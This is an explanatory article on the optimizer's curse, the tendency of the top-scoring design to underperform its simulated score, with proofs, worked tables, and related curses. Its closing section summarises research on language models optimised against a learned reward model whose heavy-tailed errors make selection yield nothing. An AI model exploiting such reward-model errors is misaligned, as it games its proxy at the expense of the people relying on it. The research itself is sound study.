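# The optimizer's curse when designs are chosen by simulated performance

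## What does it mean to choose a design by its simulated score?

Choosing a design by its simulated score means computing how well each of many possible designs would perform, then building the one with the best result. Aircraft engineers pick wing shapes this way, chemists pick molecules to synthesize, and synthetic biologists pick sets of genes to put into a cell. The chosen design usually performs worse than the computation predicted, even if the computation is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper in decision analysis, the study of how to choose among uncertain options, gave this well-known statistical flaw its name.

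### The design loop

A design problem starts with what the designer can vary. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that design aircraft wings, describes each wing by 38 numbers, 20 for the profile of its cross-section and 18 for its outline and how its shape changes along the span. Any setting of those numbers is a candidate. The aim is a high ratio of lift to drag at a required amount of lift.

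An engineer may sketch a few candidate designs, an optimization algorithm may generate thousands, and lately a language model with access to tools may propose them. If the design space is small enough, one can list every candidate, as Flynn (2026) did in *Fidelity Regret* with 21,362 combinations of genetic gates (engineered stretches of DNA that switch a gene on or off depending on what else is present in the cell). A simulator then gives each candidate a score, which is its predicted performance. The designer ranks the candidates by score and takes the top one to the workshop or lab to be built.

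Most projects repeat this loop many times. The scores from one round guide the proposals for the next, so later candidates tend to cluster where earlier scores were high.

Designers simulate mostly because it costs less than building and testing each design, but careful simulation still takes a lot of processing time. The standard tool for wings is computational fluid dynamics, which divides the air around the wing into a mesh of small cells and solves the equations of flow in them. In WingBench, this took an average of 30.4 processor-core hours per timed record. AeroTransformer, a neural network trained on stored runs of this kind, estimates the same quantities in about a second.

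Each search in the benchmark may request up to 4,096 of the network's quick estimates, which take a little over an hour to compute. Simulating the same 4,096 wings with fluid dynamics would take almost eleven months on a single sixteen-core machine. So the network screens the wings, and the fluid dynamics code simulates at most 32 of them per search.

### Scores, true values and errors

A *simulator* is any computation that predicts how a design will perform, whether it solves physical equations or has learned from data. A *surrogate* is a fast learned model that imitates a slower simulator or an experiment. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes surrogates as approximations that need little computation, for use in procedures that evaluate a model many times, such as searching for the best design. A *reference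 evaluation* is an experiment or a more faithful simulation that people use to judge a simulator. It is more trusted than the simulator but takes more resources.

These words describe roles, and one program can fill several of them. The fluid-dynamics code is the reference evaluation for AeroTransformer, but when a metal wing is tested in a wind tunnel, the same code is another simulator with its own errors.

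The reference may itself contain errors. Flynn combines laboratory measurements of single gates into predictions for whole circuits, but nobody measured the whole circuits, so the error from combining the parts is unknown. Yang and colleagues say their checks do not show that their results are independent of the mesh.

The *true value* of a candidate is the performance it would actually have if someone built it. Its *simulated score* is the performance that the simulator predicts. *Simulator error* is the difference between them. For candidate number $i$, with true value $v_i$, score $s_i$ and error $e_i$,

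$$e_i = s_i - v_i, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad s_i = v_i + e_i .$$

If high scores are good, a positive error makes the design look better than it is. Where low scores are good, as with mechanical stress, we flip the sign before comparing. Engineering papers may use the opposite convention for error. For example, *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) subtracts the prediction from the truth, so an error that makes a design look too good is negative.

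### Where the error comes from

Some simulators average the outcome over a random sample of possible conditions, so a second run with fresh draws gives a slightly different score. *Sampling noise* is the part of the error that comes from those draws, and it shrinks as the number of draws grows. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) maps the estimated usefulness of possible experiments, and the map made with sample sizes of ten thousand varies less than the one made with a thousand. For a plain average, taking a hundred times as many draws cuts the typical noise to a tenth.

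*Numerical approximation* is a different problem, which arises because a computer rarely solves the equations of flow or stress exactly. It divides the object into a mesh of finite pieces, and the answer depends somewhat on their size. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) gives an example from power modules, the electronic components that switch large currents. For some designs, changing the mesh changed the computed stress in the ceramic by between −15.9% and +15.1%. Running the program again on the same mesh would give the same wrong number. A finer mesh usually reduces the error but takes longer to compute, and each run in that study already took 2.9 hours on average.

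*Model error* comes from wrong physics, parameters or training data. The fast simulator in Flynn's study computes how strongly each gate switches. It leaves out metabolic load, the burden on the cell of running the extra genes, so it gives top scores to gates that slow the cell's growth.

Flynn acknowledges that the gap between the two scores mixes a difference in accuracy with a difference in what each score measures. The simulator was never a model of growth, so one could argue that leaving growth out is hardly an error. But for someone who needs a cell that both runs the circuit and grows, the simulated score is wrong whichever difference causes the gap. One therefore has to decide what "performance" covers before talking about a design's true value.

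Engineers separate these problems through verification and validation, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which it may not do if the mesh is too coarse. Validation means checking that they are the right equations, which requires independent data from the real system. The survey also borrows the term *model discrepancy* from the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan. It means the systematic difference between the real system and the model's output that remains even with the best possible parameter settings. Fitting the parameters to data can hide this difference, because the fitted values shift to make up for the missing physics and then look more precise than they should.

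In practice nobody can cleanly divide an observed error among these sources. Smyl splits total error into structural, parameter and numerical parts, but warns that the split is not unique and that the parts can look alike in the data. Smyl also stresses that model error is often structured, unlike the bell-shaped scatter that people usually assume for measurement error. An omitted physical effect often shifts the scores of similar designs in the same direction, and rerunning the simulation does not remove that shift.

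### What "right on average" means

People come to trust a simulator by testing it on a large batch of designs with reference results and averaging the errors. If the overestimates and underestimates cancel, the simulator is right on average over that batch. Yang and colleagues state this condition as the error having mean zero "for a randomly chosen design".

"Right on average" has another meaning, the usual one in statistics. An estimate is unbiased in this sense if repeated estimates of the same design, each with fresh noise, average out to that design's true value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's argument, uses this meaning. It suits simulators with sampling noise. A simulator without random draws returns the same error every time it runs the same design, so averaging over reruns adds no information, and "right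 on average" can only refer to an average over designs.

Neither meaning covers the winning design. The average error over a batch is the error to expect from a design picked at random, but the winner was chosen because its score was the highest, and that score includes its error. A good validation record on ordinary designs doesn't show whether the errors still cancel after this kind of selection.

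Jakeman and colleagues note that a model for design work needs accurate predictions only along the path that the optimizer takes, whereas a model for risk assessment has to be accurate across many conditions. Conversely, a simulator could be excellent over nearly the whole space of designs but poor in the small region where the search ends up, and those errors would barely affect its average error.

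### Disappointment and regret

The five candidates below are invented. Higher numbers are better.

| Candidate | True value | Simulator error | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | −3 | 69 |
| B | 80 | −4 | 76 |
| C | 75 | +9 | 84 |
| D | 68 | +2 | 70 |
| E | 78 | −4 | 74 |

The errors add up to zero, so the simulator is right on average over these five designs. The designer builds C, the *selected design*, because it has the highest score, 84. Its true value is 75. *Disappointment* is the simulated score of the selected design minus its true value, in this case 9. *Regret* is the true value of the best available candidate minus the true value of the selected design. The best candidate here is B, worth 80, so regret is 5. A better design that nobody proposed does not count toward regret.

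The same two quantities appear in A/B tests, experiments in which a firm shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups of people and keeps the version that did best. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, define both for that setting, calling disappointment the "selective winner's curse", and connect them with an identity. In the terms used for designs, it reads

$$\text{disappointment} = \text{regret} + (\text{top score} - \text{best true value}).$$

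For the table this gives 9 = 5 + (84 − 80). The equation follows from algebra alone, since the best true value cancels, but it shows that one of the two quantities can change without the other.

Berman and colleagues point out that regret depends only on which option one picks, not on its estimate. If the simulator's maker adds 10 points to every score in the table, C still wins and regret is still 5, but disappointment rises to 19. If the maker instead subtracts 9 from every score, C's score becomes 75, which is exactly what it delivers, and disappointment disappears. The project still loses 5 points by not building B, because the correction doesn't change which design wins.

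Disappointment can also occur without regret. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the original paper, tabulate a case in which three alternatives have identical true values. Regret is zero whichever alternative is chosen, but the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the error in each estimate.

In one of the searches that Yang and colleagues recorded, an AI agent tested a wing with a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 18.30, and fluid dynamics gave 16.04. The next wing had a higher prediction, 19.08, but did worse, at 15.74. If fluid dynamics counts as the truth, choosing between these two wings on predicted score alone would have led to a disappointment of 3.34 but a regret of only 0.30. Both predictions were much too high, but by similar enough amounts that choosing the worse wing would have lost little performance.

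Whether disappointment or regret matters more depends on what the designers need. A manufacturer that has promised an airline a certain fuel consumption has to worry about disappointment, because the contract specifies that figure. A team that only wants the best wing it can get should care about regret, and may not mind if every score is inflated as long as the designs are ranked correctly.

Regret is also harder to measure than disappointment. Measuring disappointment requires a reference evaluation of only the selected design, while measuring regret in principle requires one for every candidate, since the best could be anywhere in the ranking. That is why Flynn, who measures regret using reference scores in place of true values, works with design spaces small enough to enumerate in full.

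A designer choosing from the table above would see only the last column, perhaps with millions of rows, and an 84 at the top. The question is how much of that 84 they should believe, given that it is the highest score in the column, and how they could find out before they build.

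## Why does the best score flatter the design that gets it?

If the highest simulated score is 84, the designer should usually expect that design to perform below 84. Picking the highest score selects for errors that happened to raise the score as well as for good design, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

### From oil leases to decision analysis

Oil companies ran into this problem at auctions. The right to drill on a tract is worth about the same to every company, because the same oil lies under it whoever wins, but no company knows how much oil there is. Each company bids based on its own estimate. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, argued in 1971 that the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the tract. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average for all the tracts it bids on but too high on average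 for the tracts it wins. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, their article was the first to use the term *winner's curse*. The mathematical model in the 1975 paper *On Competitive Bidding* supported their hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally.

Teachers reproduce the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid is usually well below the coins' value, but the winning bid is above it. Bazerman and Samuelson demonstrated the winner's curse experimentally in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (1983) and found that its size depended partly on how uncertain the bidders were.

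Such overestimates can also arise without rival bidders. Brown (1974) looked at firms that estimate the returns of possible investments and adopt the promising ones. The firms reject projects with low estimates, so the estimates for the adopted projects look over-optimistic even if the forecasters are unbiased. Harrison and March (1984) studied the same pattern in organizations. They called a decision's actual value minus its estimated value the *postdecision surprise*. Disappointment, as defined for designs, is this quantity with the sign reversed.

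Smith and Winkler open their 2006 paper with an executive whose analysts recommend an investment. The analysis looks fair, but earlier recommendations turned out somewhat worse than promised, and she wonders whether she is right to be sceptical. They conclude that she is, because of the optimizer's curse, and propose a Bayesian correction. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls that he, Rogard and Lu independently reached a similar result and published it a year later. They studied plans made up of many two-way choices. If the planner takes the option with the higher estimated payoff at each choice and then uses those same estimates to value the whole plan, the total is too high.

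The mistake is in the estimate of what the decision will deliver, but Gelman stresses that the decision itself isn't bad. If all the scores are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the top scorer is still the best choice, though it isn't as good as its score suggests.

The optimizer's curse is easy to confuse with the winner's curse. In an auction, many bidders each estimate the value of one object, and the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win. In a design study, one team estimates the values of many designs and picks the one with the highest estimate. The arithmetic is closely related, because such an auction resembles a design study in which every candidate has the same true value. But a bidder must also anticipate rivals' bids and can lose money by misjudging them, whereas a designer has no rivals. Marks (2013) makes the same distinction in *The Satisficer's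 Curse*, saying that the winner's curse requires competition while the optimizer's curse requires only a choice among uncertain prospects.

Many researchers use the older name, "winner's curse", for both the auction effect and the optimizer's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) applies it to over-optimistic estimates of the benefits of refugee-matching policies, which involve no bidding.

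### The proof

The argument compares two designs on the list. Call the selected design $w$, for winner, and the truly best design $b$. They may be the same design. With $s$ for simulated score, $v$ for true value and $e$ for simulator error, as before,

$$e_w = s_w - v_w \;\ge\; s_w - v_b \;\ge\; s_b - v_b = e_b .$$

The first inequality holds because no design has a higher true value than $b$, so subtracting $v_b$ instead of $v_w$ cannot give a larger number. The second holds because no design has a higher score than $w$. So the winner's error is at least as large as the error of the truly best design, whatever the errors are.

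Now suppose that the scores are unbiased given the true values, so that each design's errors would average zero over many fresh scorings. The truly best design is the same one every time, because it depends only on the true values, so its error averages zero like any other. The winner can change from one round to the next, but its error is never smaller than that of $b$. Taking averages, written $\mathbb{E}$, gives

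$$\mathbb{E}[e_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[e_b] = 0 .$$

The left-hand side is the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019) gives engineering students essentially the same proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, but he calls the disappointment "regret".

The earlier identity split disappointment into regret and the gap between the top score and the best true value. That gap divides further, into the winner's lead in score over the truly best design and that design's own error:

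$$e_w = (v_b - v_w) + (s_w - s_b) + e_b .$$

In the invented table, disappointment exceeds regret by 4 points, which is C's 8-point lead in score over B plus B's error of −4. If scores are unbiased, B's error averages zero, so expected disappointment equals expected regret plus the expected lead in score. The chosen design's lead cannot be negative, so a project should expect at least as much disappointment as regret.

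Expected disappointment is exactly zero only if both brackets are zero with probability one. That happens if there is only one candidate, if the errors are too small to change which design comes top, or if all the candidates share the same error, which leaves the ranking correct. Otherwise the inequality is strict. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives the condition as some chance of selecting the wrong alternative. Expected disappointment is also positive when two designs are tied for truly best and their scores can differ, even though selecting either causes no regret.

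The proof concerns averages, so in a particular project the chosen design may still perform better than its simulated score. If the truly best design has a large negative error, the winner's error can be negative too.

### What the proof assumes

The result holds even if the errors aren't bell-shaped or independent between designs, and even if some scores are more reliable than others. These conditions affect the size of the disappointment but can't make its average negative.

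The proof requires the scores to be unbiased given the true values, which is a stronger condition than being right on average over a batch of designs. Suppose a crude simulator gives all five designs in the table the same score, 74.6, which is their average true value. If a designer picks one at random, the average error is zero. The proof fails here because the simulator underrates the design with the highest true value by 5.4 points every time.

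A simulator that is right on average can therefore avoid the optimizer's curse if it understates the differences between designs enough. Smith and Winkler deliberately shrink these differences by moving each score toward the value expected before the simulation.

For a simulator without random draws, "fresh scorings" can be understood as scores from other simulators that equally competent teams might have built, with different simplifications and training data. We then assume that these simulators, as a group, would not tend to underrate or overrate any particular design. Nobody can check this assumption directly, and there is reason to doubt it if all the teams would leave out the same physics.

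The proof also requires the list of candidates to be fixed before scoring starts. In most design loops, early scores influence which candidates come later, so errors in those scores help determine which design on the list is truly best. The error in that design's score then need not average zero, so the proof doesn't apply without changes.

### Three alternatives

Smith and Winkler's simplest example is the case, mentioned earlier, of three alternatives with identical true values. The true values are all zero, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest estimate is too low only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, so the winner looks better than it is seven times in eight.

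To get the average size of the overestimate, let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a single estimate is at most $x$. The highest of three independent estimates is at most $x$ only if all three are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^3$. The mean of that distribution is

$$\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85 .$$

As all the true values are zero, this is also the expected disappointment. It grows as the number of alternatives increases.

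Equal true values are the worst case, because no analysis could tell the alternatives apart. Smith and Winkler then set the true values to −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the errors the same. As Δ grows, the best alternative gets the highest estimate more often, and the disappointment shrinks.

The disappointment figures that they originally published for this example were wrong. In February 2007 Smith and Winkler issued a correction, thanking Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants for spotting the error. Some of the values are:

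| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best alternative | Expected disappointment, as first published | Expected disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The corrected results show that much of the disappointment remains even when the candidates differ noticeably. At a separation of 1.0, where the gap between neighbouring alternatives is as large as the typical error, the analyst makes the right choice 73% of the time, but more than 60% of the initial disappointment remains. The original figure suggested that only about a quarter did. Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce the old numbers twelve years after the correction.

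Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model but don't say what the error was. The old numbers are consistent with subtracting the true value of the best alternative rather than the selected one. At a separation of 1.0, the top estimate averages about 1.22, and subtracting the best alternative's true value of 1.0 gives the published 0.22. But the best alternative isn't always selected. The true value of the selected alternative averages only about 0.68, and subtracting that gives the correct 0.54. The difference between the two figures, 0.32, is the expected regret.

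Much disappointment remains when the choice is usually right, because even a correct choice tends to come with an inflated estimate. The best alternative's error averages zero over all the rounds, but it tends to lose when its error is strongly negative, so its errors in the rounds it wins average more than zero. In the rounds it loses, another alternative has usually won with the help of a positive error.

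Smith and Winkler also consider estimates that share part of their error, as when every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there. For example, two equally good alternatives might each be equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by 10 points. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average disappointment is 5 points. If the errors are always identical, the selected alternative is overestimated half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. If they are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and the disappointment is 10 points.

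Shared errors, which are common in simulation, thus reduce the disappointment that comes from selection, but they don't make the scores accurate.

### Regression to the mean

Students who come top in one exam tend to do less well in the next, because a top mark usually takes some luck as well as ability, and the luck doesn't carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For the same reason, when a lab builds and tests the design that scored best in simulation, the result tends to be lower than its simulated score.

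Regression to the mean affects both ends of a ranking. Designs with very low scores tend to be better than their scores. In the invented table, candidate A had the lowest score, 69, but a true value of 72. Engineers rarely notice this because they don't build the designs at the bottom. They build the ones at the top, which mostly turn out worse than their scores.

Estimating how far a high score should fall back requires knowing how much the true values vary compared with the errors. If both are bell-shaped and vary equally, a design that scores 10 points above average has a true value about 5 points above average. The proof of the optimizer's curse, by contrast, works for any fixed set of true values, however they are distributed, but it establishes only the direction of the error, not its size.

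### Accepting the first design that passes

Many engineers accept the first design whose score meets a specification, such as a load the part must carry, instead of looking for the best one. Choosing an option because it is good enough is called *satisficing*, and Marks calls the resulting overestimate the *satisficer's curse*.

The reason is even simpler than for the optimizer's curse. A design with true value $v$ passes a specification $c$ only if its error is at least $c - v$. This condition removes the lowest errors and keeps the rest, and the average of what is left can't be lower than the average of the whole:

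$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid e \ge c - v] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[e] = 0 .$$

The inequality is strict whenever the design could either pass or fail. With bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of one, the size of the effect depends on how good the design really is:

| True value compared with the specification | Chance of passing | Average error when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 below | 16% | +1.53 |
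| equal | 50% | +0.80 |
| 1 above | 84% | +0.29 |

Designs that comfortably meet the specification can pass without much positive error, so their scores are only slightly inflated. A design that falls short needs a large positive error to pass. If most candidates are poor, many of those that pass will actually fall short of the specification.

The satisficer's curse can affect a single design tested once, whereas the optimizer's curse needs at least two candidates. Testing several designs in turn doesn't remove the satisficer's curse. If the errors are independent, earlier failures give no information about the error of the design that finally passes.

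Marks considers the satisficer's curse the most general of the three curses. There is a good case for this, because the winner of a ranking has also passed a threshold set by its best rival's score. When errors are independent, it follows that any candidate's error averages at least zero over the rounds it wins. When errors are correlated, this shorter argument fails because the rivals' scores carry information about the winner's error, but the earlier proof still holds.

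### Why the effect is hard to find in records

Smith and Winkler expect the optimizer's curse to be common but concede that it may be hard to demonstrate with real data. One reason is that they define the true value as the expected value a complete analysis would give with unlimited time and money, whereas a firm observes only one outcome, which also depends on chance. Clemen and Kwit (2001), in *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, note that decision analysts typically work on one-time projects, which makes it hard for organizations to document what the analysis was worth. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö add that few firms keep careful records of their estimates, and that such records are likely to be confidential. Even complete records wouldn't show what the rejected alternatives would have delivered.

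Almost any shortfall also has more than one possible explanation. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite findings that 90% of large transport projects worldwide run over budget, by 27.6% on average. Researchers have usually blamed over-optimistic planners, or promoters who understate costs to get their projects approved, but selection can produce the same pattern without either.

A firm that mistakes selection for bias can become too cautious. *Naive Calibration* (2022) describes an entrepreneur whose estimates are right on average over all the projects she considers. She accepts only projects with high estimates, so her records cover only those projects, and their estimates exceed their returns on average. She concludes that her estimates are biased and raises her threshold for accepting projects. The projects that pass the higher threshold look even more overestimated, so she becomes more cautious still.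 A lab that tests only its top-scoring designs and judges the simulator by those tests could make the same mistake.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated a hundred decisions in which bias caused about 44% of the total disappointment and selection caused the rest. A standard regression on the selected alternatives alone attributed all of the disappointment to bias. A method that also used the estimates of the rejected alternatives attributed 49% to bias.

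Vilkkumaa and Liesiö then applied this approach to 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of about 11%. Selection among bids could not have inflated the overruns on the 131 projects that had only one bid, so they used those overruns to estimate how far bids understate costs in general. They attribute 67% of the total overrun to selection and 24% to bias, and leave 9% unexplained.

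The 95% intervals for these shares are wide, from 49% to 82% for selection and from 0% to 45% for bias, and the estimate of bias assumes that the 131 single-bid projects are like the rest. A bid is also a less neutral estimate than a simulated score, because it is an offer from a contractor who wants the job. Contractors may charge more for items they expect the department to have underestimated, and so earn more without raising the total bid.

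Simulated designs should be easier to study than road contracts, because the scores of rejected candidates are usually kept. A lab with enough money can also build some of those candidates, or simulate them more accurately, to find out how well they perform.

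## How fast does the shortfall grow with more candidates and stronger search?

If a simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected shortfall rises steeply over the first few dozen candidates and slowly after that. If the designs are also equally good, a million candidates produce only 1.5 times the shortfall of a thousand. But with some kinds of error, searching longer is much less worthwhile, and a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates can have the effect of searching many more designs than it simulates.

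### Equally good candidates

The calculation that gave 0.85 for Smith and Winkler's three equal alternatives works for any number of candidates, with $\Phi(x)^N$ in place of $\Phi(x)^3$. Ben-Haim uses this to derive the mean of the highest of $N$ independent standard normal draws,

$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\varphi(x)\,dx ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. (With a capital $N$, $e_N$ is a fixed number for each length of list, not the error of a particular design.) If each error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected disappointment is $\sigma e_N$.

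For long lists, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, a paper about investment strategies, use the approximation

$$e_N \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2.718\,N}\right), \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577 .$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability $p$. The approximation is already close with ten candidates: it gives 1.57, and the exact value is 1.54.

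| Candidates $N$ | Expected maximum $e_N$ | Upper bound $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The shortfall grows slowly because large normal errors are rare. The chance that a draw exceeds $x$ falls roughly as $\exp(-x^2/2)$, and the highest of $N$ draws is usually near the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds. Setting $\exp(-x^2/2)$ equal to $1/N$ gives $x = \sqrt{2\ln N}$.

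A short argument shows that this is a true upper bound. For any positive number $t$ and standard normal draws $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\exp(t\,e_N) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(t \max_i x_i)\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(t\,x_i)\big] \;=\; N\exp(t^2/2).$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upward, and the second because the largest term in a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $e_N \le \ln N/t + t/2$, and the right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The argument does not require independent draws, so the bound also covers correlated normal errors.

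A rough count of candidates is good enough in practice, because doubling a list of about a thousand adds only about $0.2\sigma$ to the expected disappointment. Even with a billion candidates, the scale that drug-docking libraries have now reached, $e_N$ is only about 6.1.

### Candidates that really differ

In most lists, some designs are better than others. Suppose the true values also follow a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and are independent of the errors. The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and the top score is on average $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\;e_N$ above $\mu$.

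With bell-shaped true values and errors, each contributes to an unusually high score in proportion to its variance. So a design that scores $d$ above the mean has a true value that is on average $d\,\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ above it. This holds for the winner too. Once we know the winner's own score, the scores of the other candidates tell us nothing more about its true value. Multiplying the winner's lead over the mean by the two shares gives

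$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\;e_N}_{\text{top score above }\mu} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\;e_N}_{\text{real merit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\;e_N}_{\text{error}} .$$

The last term is the expected disappointment. If $\tau$ is zero, it becomes $\sigma e_N$, as before. In the table, $\tau = 1$ and all values are measured from the average design.

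| Error size $\sigma$ | Candidates | Top score | True value of the winner | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 10.87 | 2.17 | 8.70 |

When errors are as large as the real differences between designs, error makes up on average half of the selected design's lead over the average design, however many candidates there are. Under these assumptions, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the selected design's expected value from 2.29 to 3.44, but the amount by which its score overstates that value also rises from 2.29 to 3.44. Regret, the gap between the truly best design and the selected one, grows too. The best of a thousand designs has an expected value of 3.24, which is 0.95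 more than that of the selected design, and among a million designs the gap is 1.42.

The table also shows that a worse simulator produces higher top scores. A team that chose between two simulators by their winners' scores would pick the one with larger errors and end up with worse designs. For a team searching a thousand candidates with an error size of 2, halving the error would improve the chosen design slightly more than expanding the search to a million candidates.

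### Errors that candidates share

Smith and Winkler's example of two alternatives showed that shared errors reduce disappointment, and the normal model gives the size of the reduction. Suppose the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$. We can then write each error as a common part plus an individual part,

$$e_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\;c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;z_i\right),$$

where $c$ and all the $z_i$ are independent standard normal draws. The common part $c$ shifts every score equally, so only the individual parts affect the selection. For equally good candidates the expected disappointment becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_N$.

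A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes less than a third of the disappointment, and a correlation of 0.9 removes about two thirds. If true values also vary, $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ replaces $\sigma^2$ in the formula for merit and error. With $\tau=\sigma=1$ and a thousand candidates, increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.9 raises the winner's expected true value from 2.29 to 3.09 and reduces the disappointment from 2.29 to 0.31.

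The common error stays in the scores, however, and at a correlation of 0.9 it has a standard deviation of $0.95\sigma$.

Errors may also be shared within families of similar designs but not between families. Suppose a thousand equally good candidates fall into ten families of a hundred, and all the designs in a family have the same error. There are then only ten different errors, and the expected disappointment is $1.54\sigma$ instead of $3.24\sigma$. The disappointment depends on how many errors can differ, which may be much smaller than the number of candidates.

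### Errors that are larger for unusual designs

A surrogate's training data usually includes few unusual designs, so its errors on them tend to be larger. For example, a list might contain 990 familiar designs with an error size of 1 and ten unusual designs with an error size of 3, all equally good. The best score among the familiar designs averages about 3.24, while the best among the unusual ones averages 4.62. The unusual designs make up 1% of the list, but one of them has the top score about 77% of the time.

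Fifty randomly chosen designs would probably include no unusual ones, but choosing by score favors unusual designs because high scores are easiest to get where the errors are largest.

As the list of candidates grows, with the shares of familiar and unusual designs held fixed, the winner almost always comes from the unusual group, whose simulated scores have larger errors. This can help if the unusual designs also vary more in true quality, since the best designs may be among them. But if their true quality varies no more than that of the familiar designs, an unusual design chosen for its high score will on average perform worse than a familiar one with the same score.

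### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal model, the winner keeps improving as the list grows, but this depends on how rare very large errors are. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the simulator is exact except on one design in 10,000, where it fails, perhaps because its mesh breaks down. Half of these failures add 10 points to the score and half subtract 10, so the simulator is still right on average.

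| Candidates | Chance that the list contains a flattering failure | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3.08 |
| 10,000 | 39% | 2.39 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1.10 |

Beyond some point, adding candidates makes the result worse, because the longer list almost certainly includes a design whose simulation fails in a way that inflates its score, and that design is chosen. A validation test on 300 random designs would have only a 3% chance of including a failure in either direction.

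All the failures in this example are the same size, so lengthening the list further would eventually raise the true value of the chosen design again. Among a million candidates, about fifty would have scores inflated by a failure, and the best-scoring one would have a true value of about 2.2. With *heavy-tailed* errors, the true value may never recover, because a longer list can always include a larger error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows.

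*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in language models trained to earn high scores from a reward model, which is a learned imitation of human judgement. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper writes the score as $V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error, and asks how the average true value of options scoring at least $t$ changes as $t$ rises.

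They prove that under certain conditions this average falls back to the average of all options, so selection yields nothing. The error must be independent of the true value, and the true value must have a finite mean. The error's tail must be heavy in a slightly stronger sense called *subexponential*, which covers power laws and the lognormal distribution. And the tail of the true value must be much thinner than that of the error. Precisely, for some $p>1$,

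$$\frac{t^{\,p}\,\Pr(V>t)}{\Pr(X>t)} \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty .$$

Suppose two designs, with true values of 0 and 1, each need a score of 10 to pass. The worse design needs an error of at least 10, and the better one needs at least 9. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the better design is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. If the chance of an error above $x$ instead falls as $1/x^3$, the better design is only 37% more likely to pass, and this advantage shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises.

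The theorem is about passing a threshold, but it also applies to picking the best of a list. If candidates are independent, then given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the designs that score higher. So the runner-up's score acts as the threshold, and it rises as the list grows.

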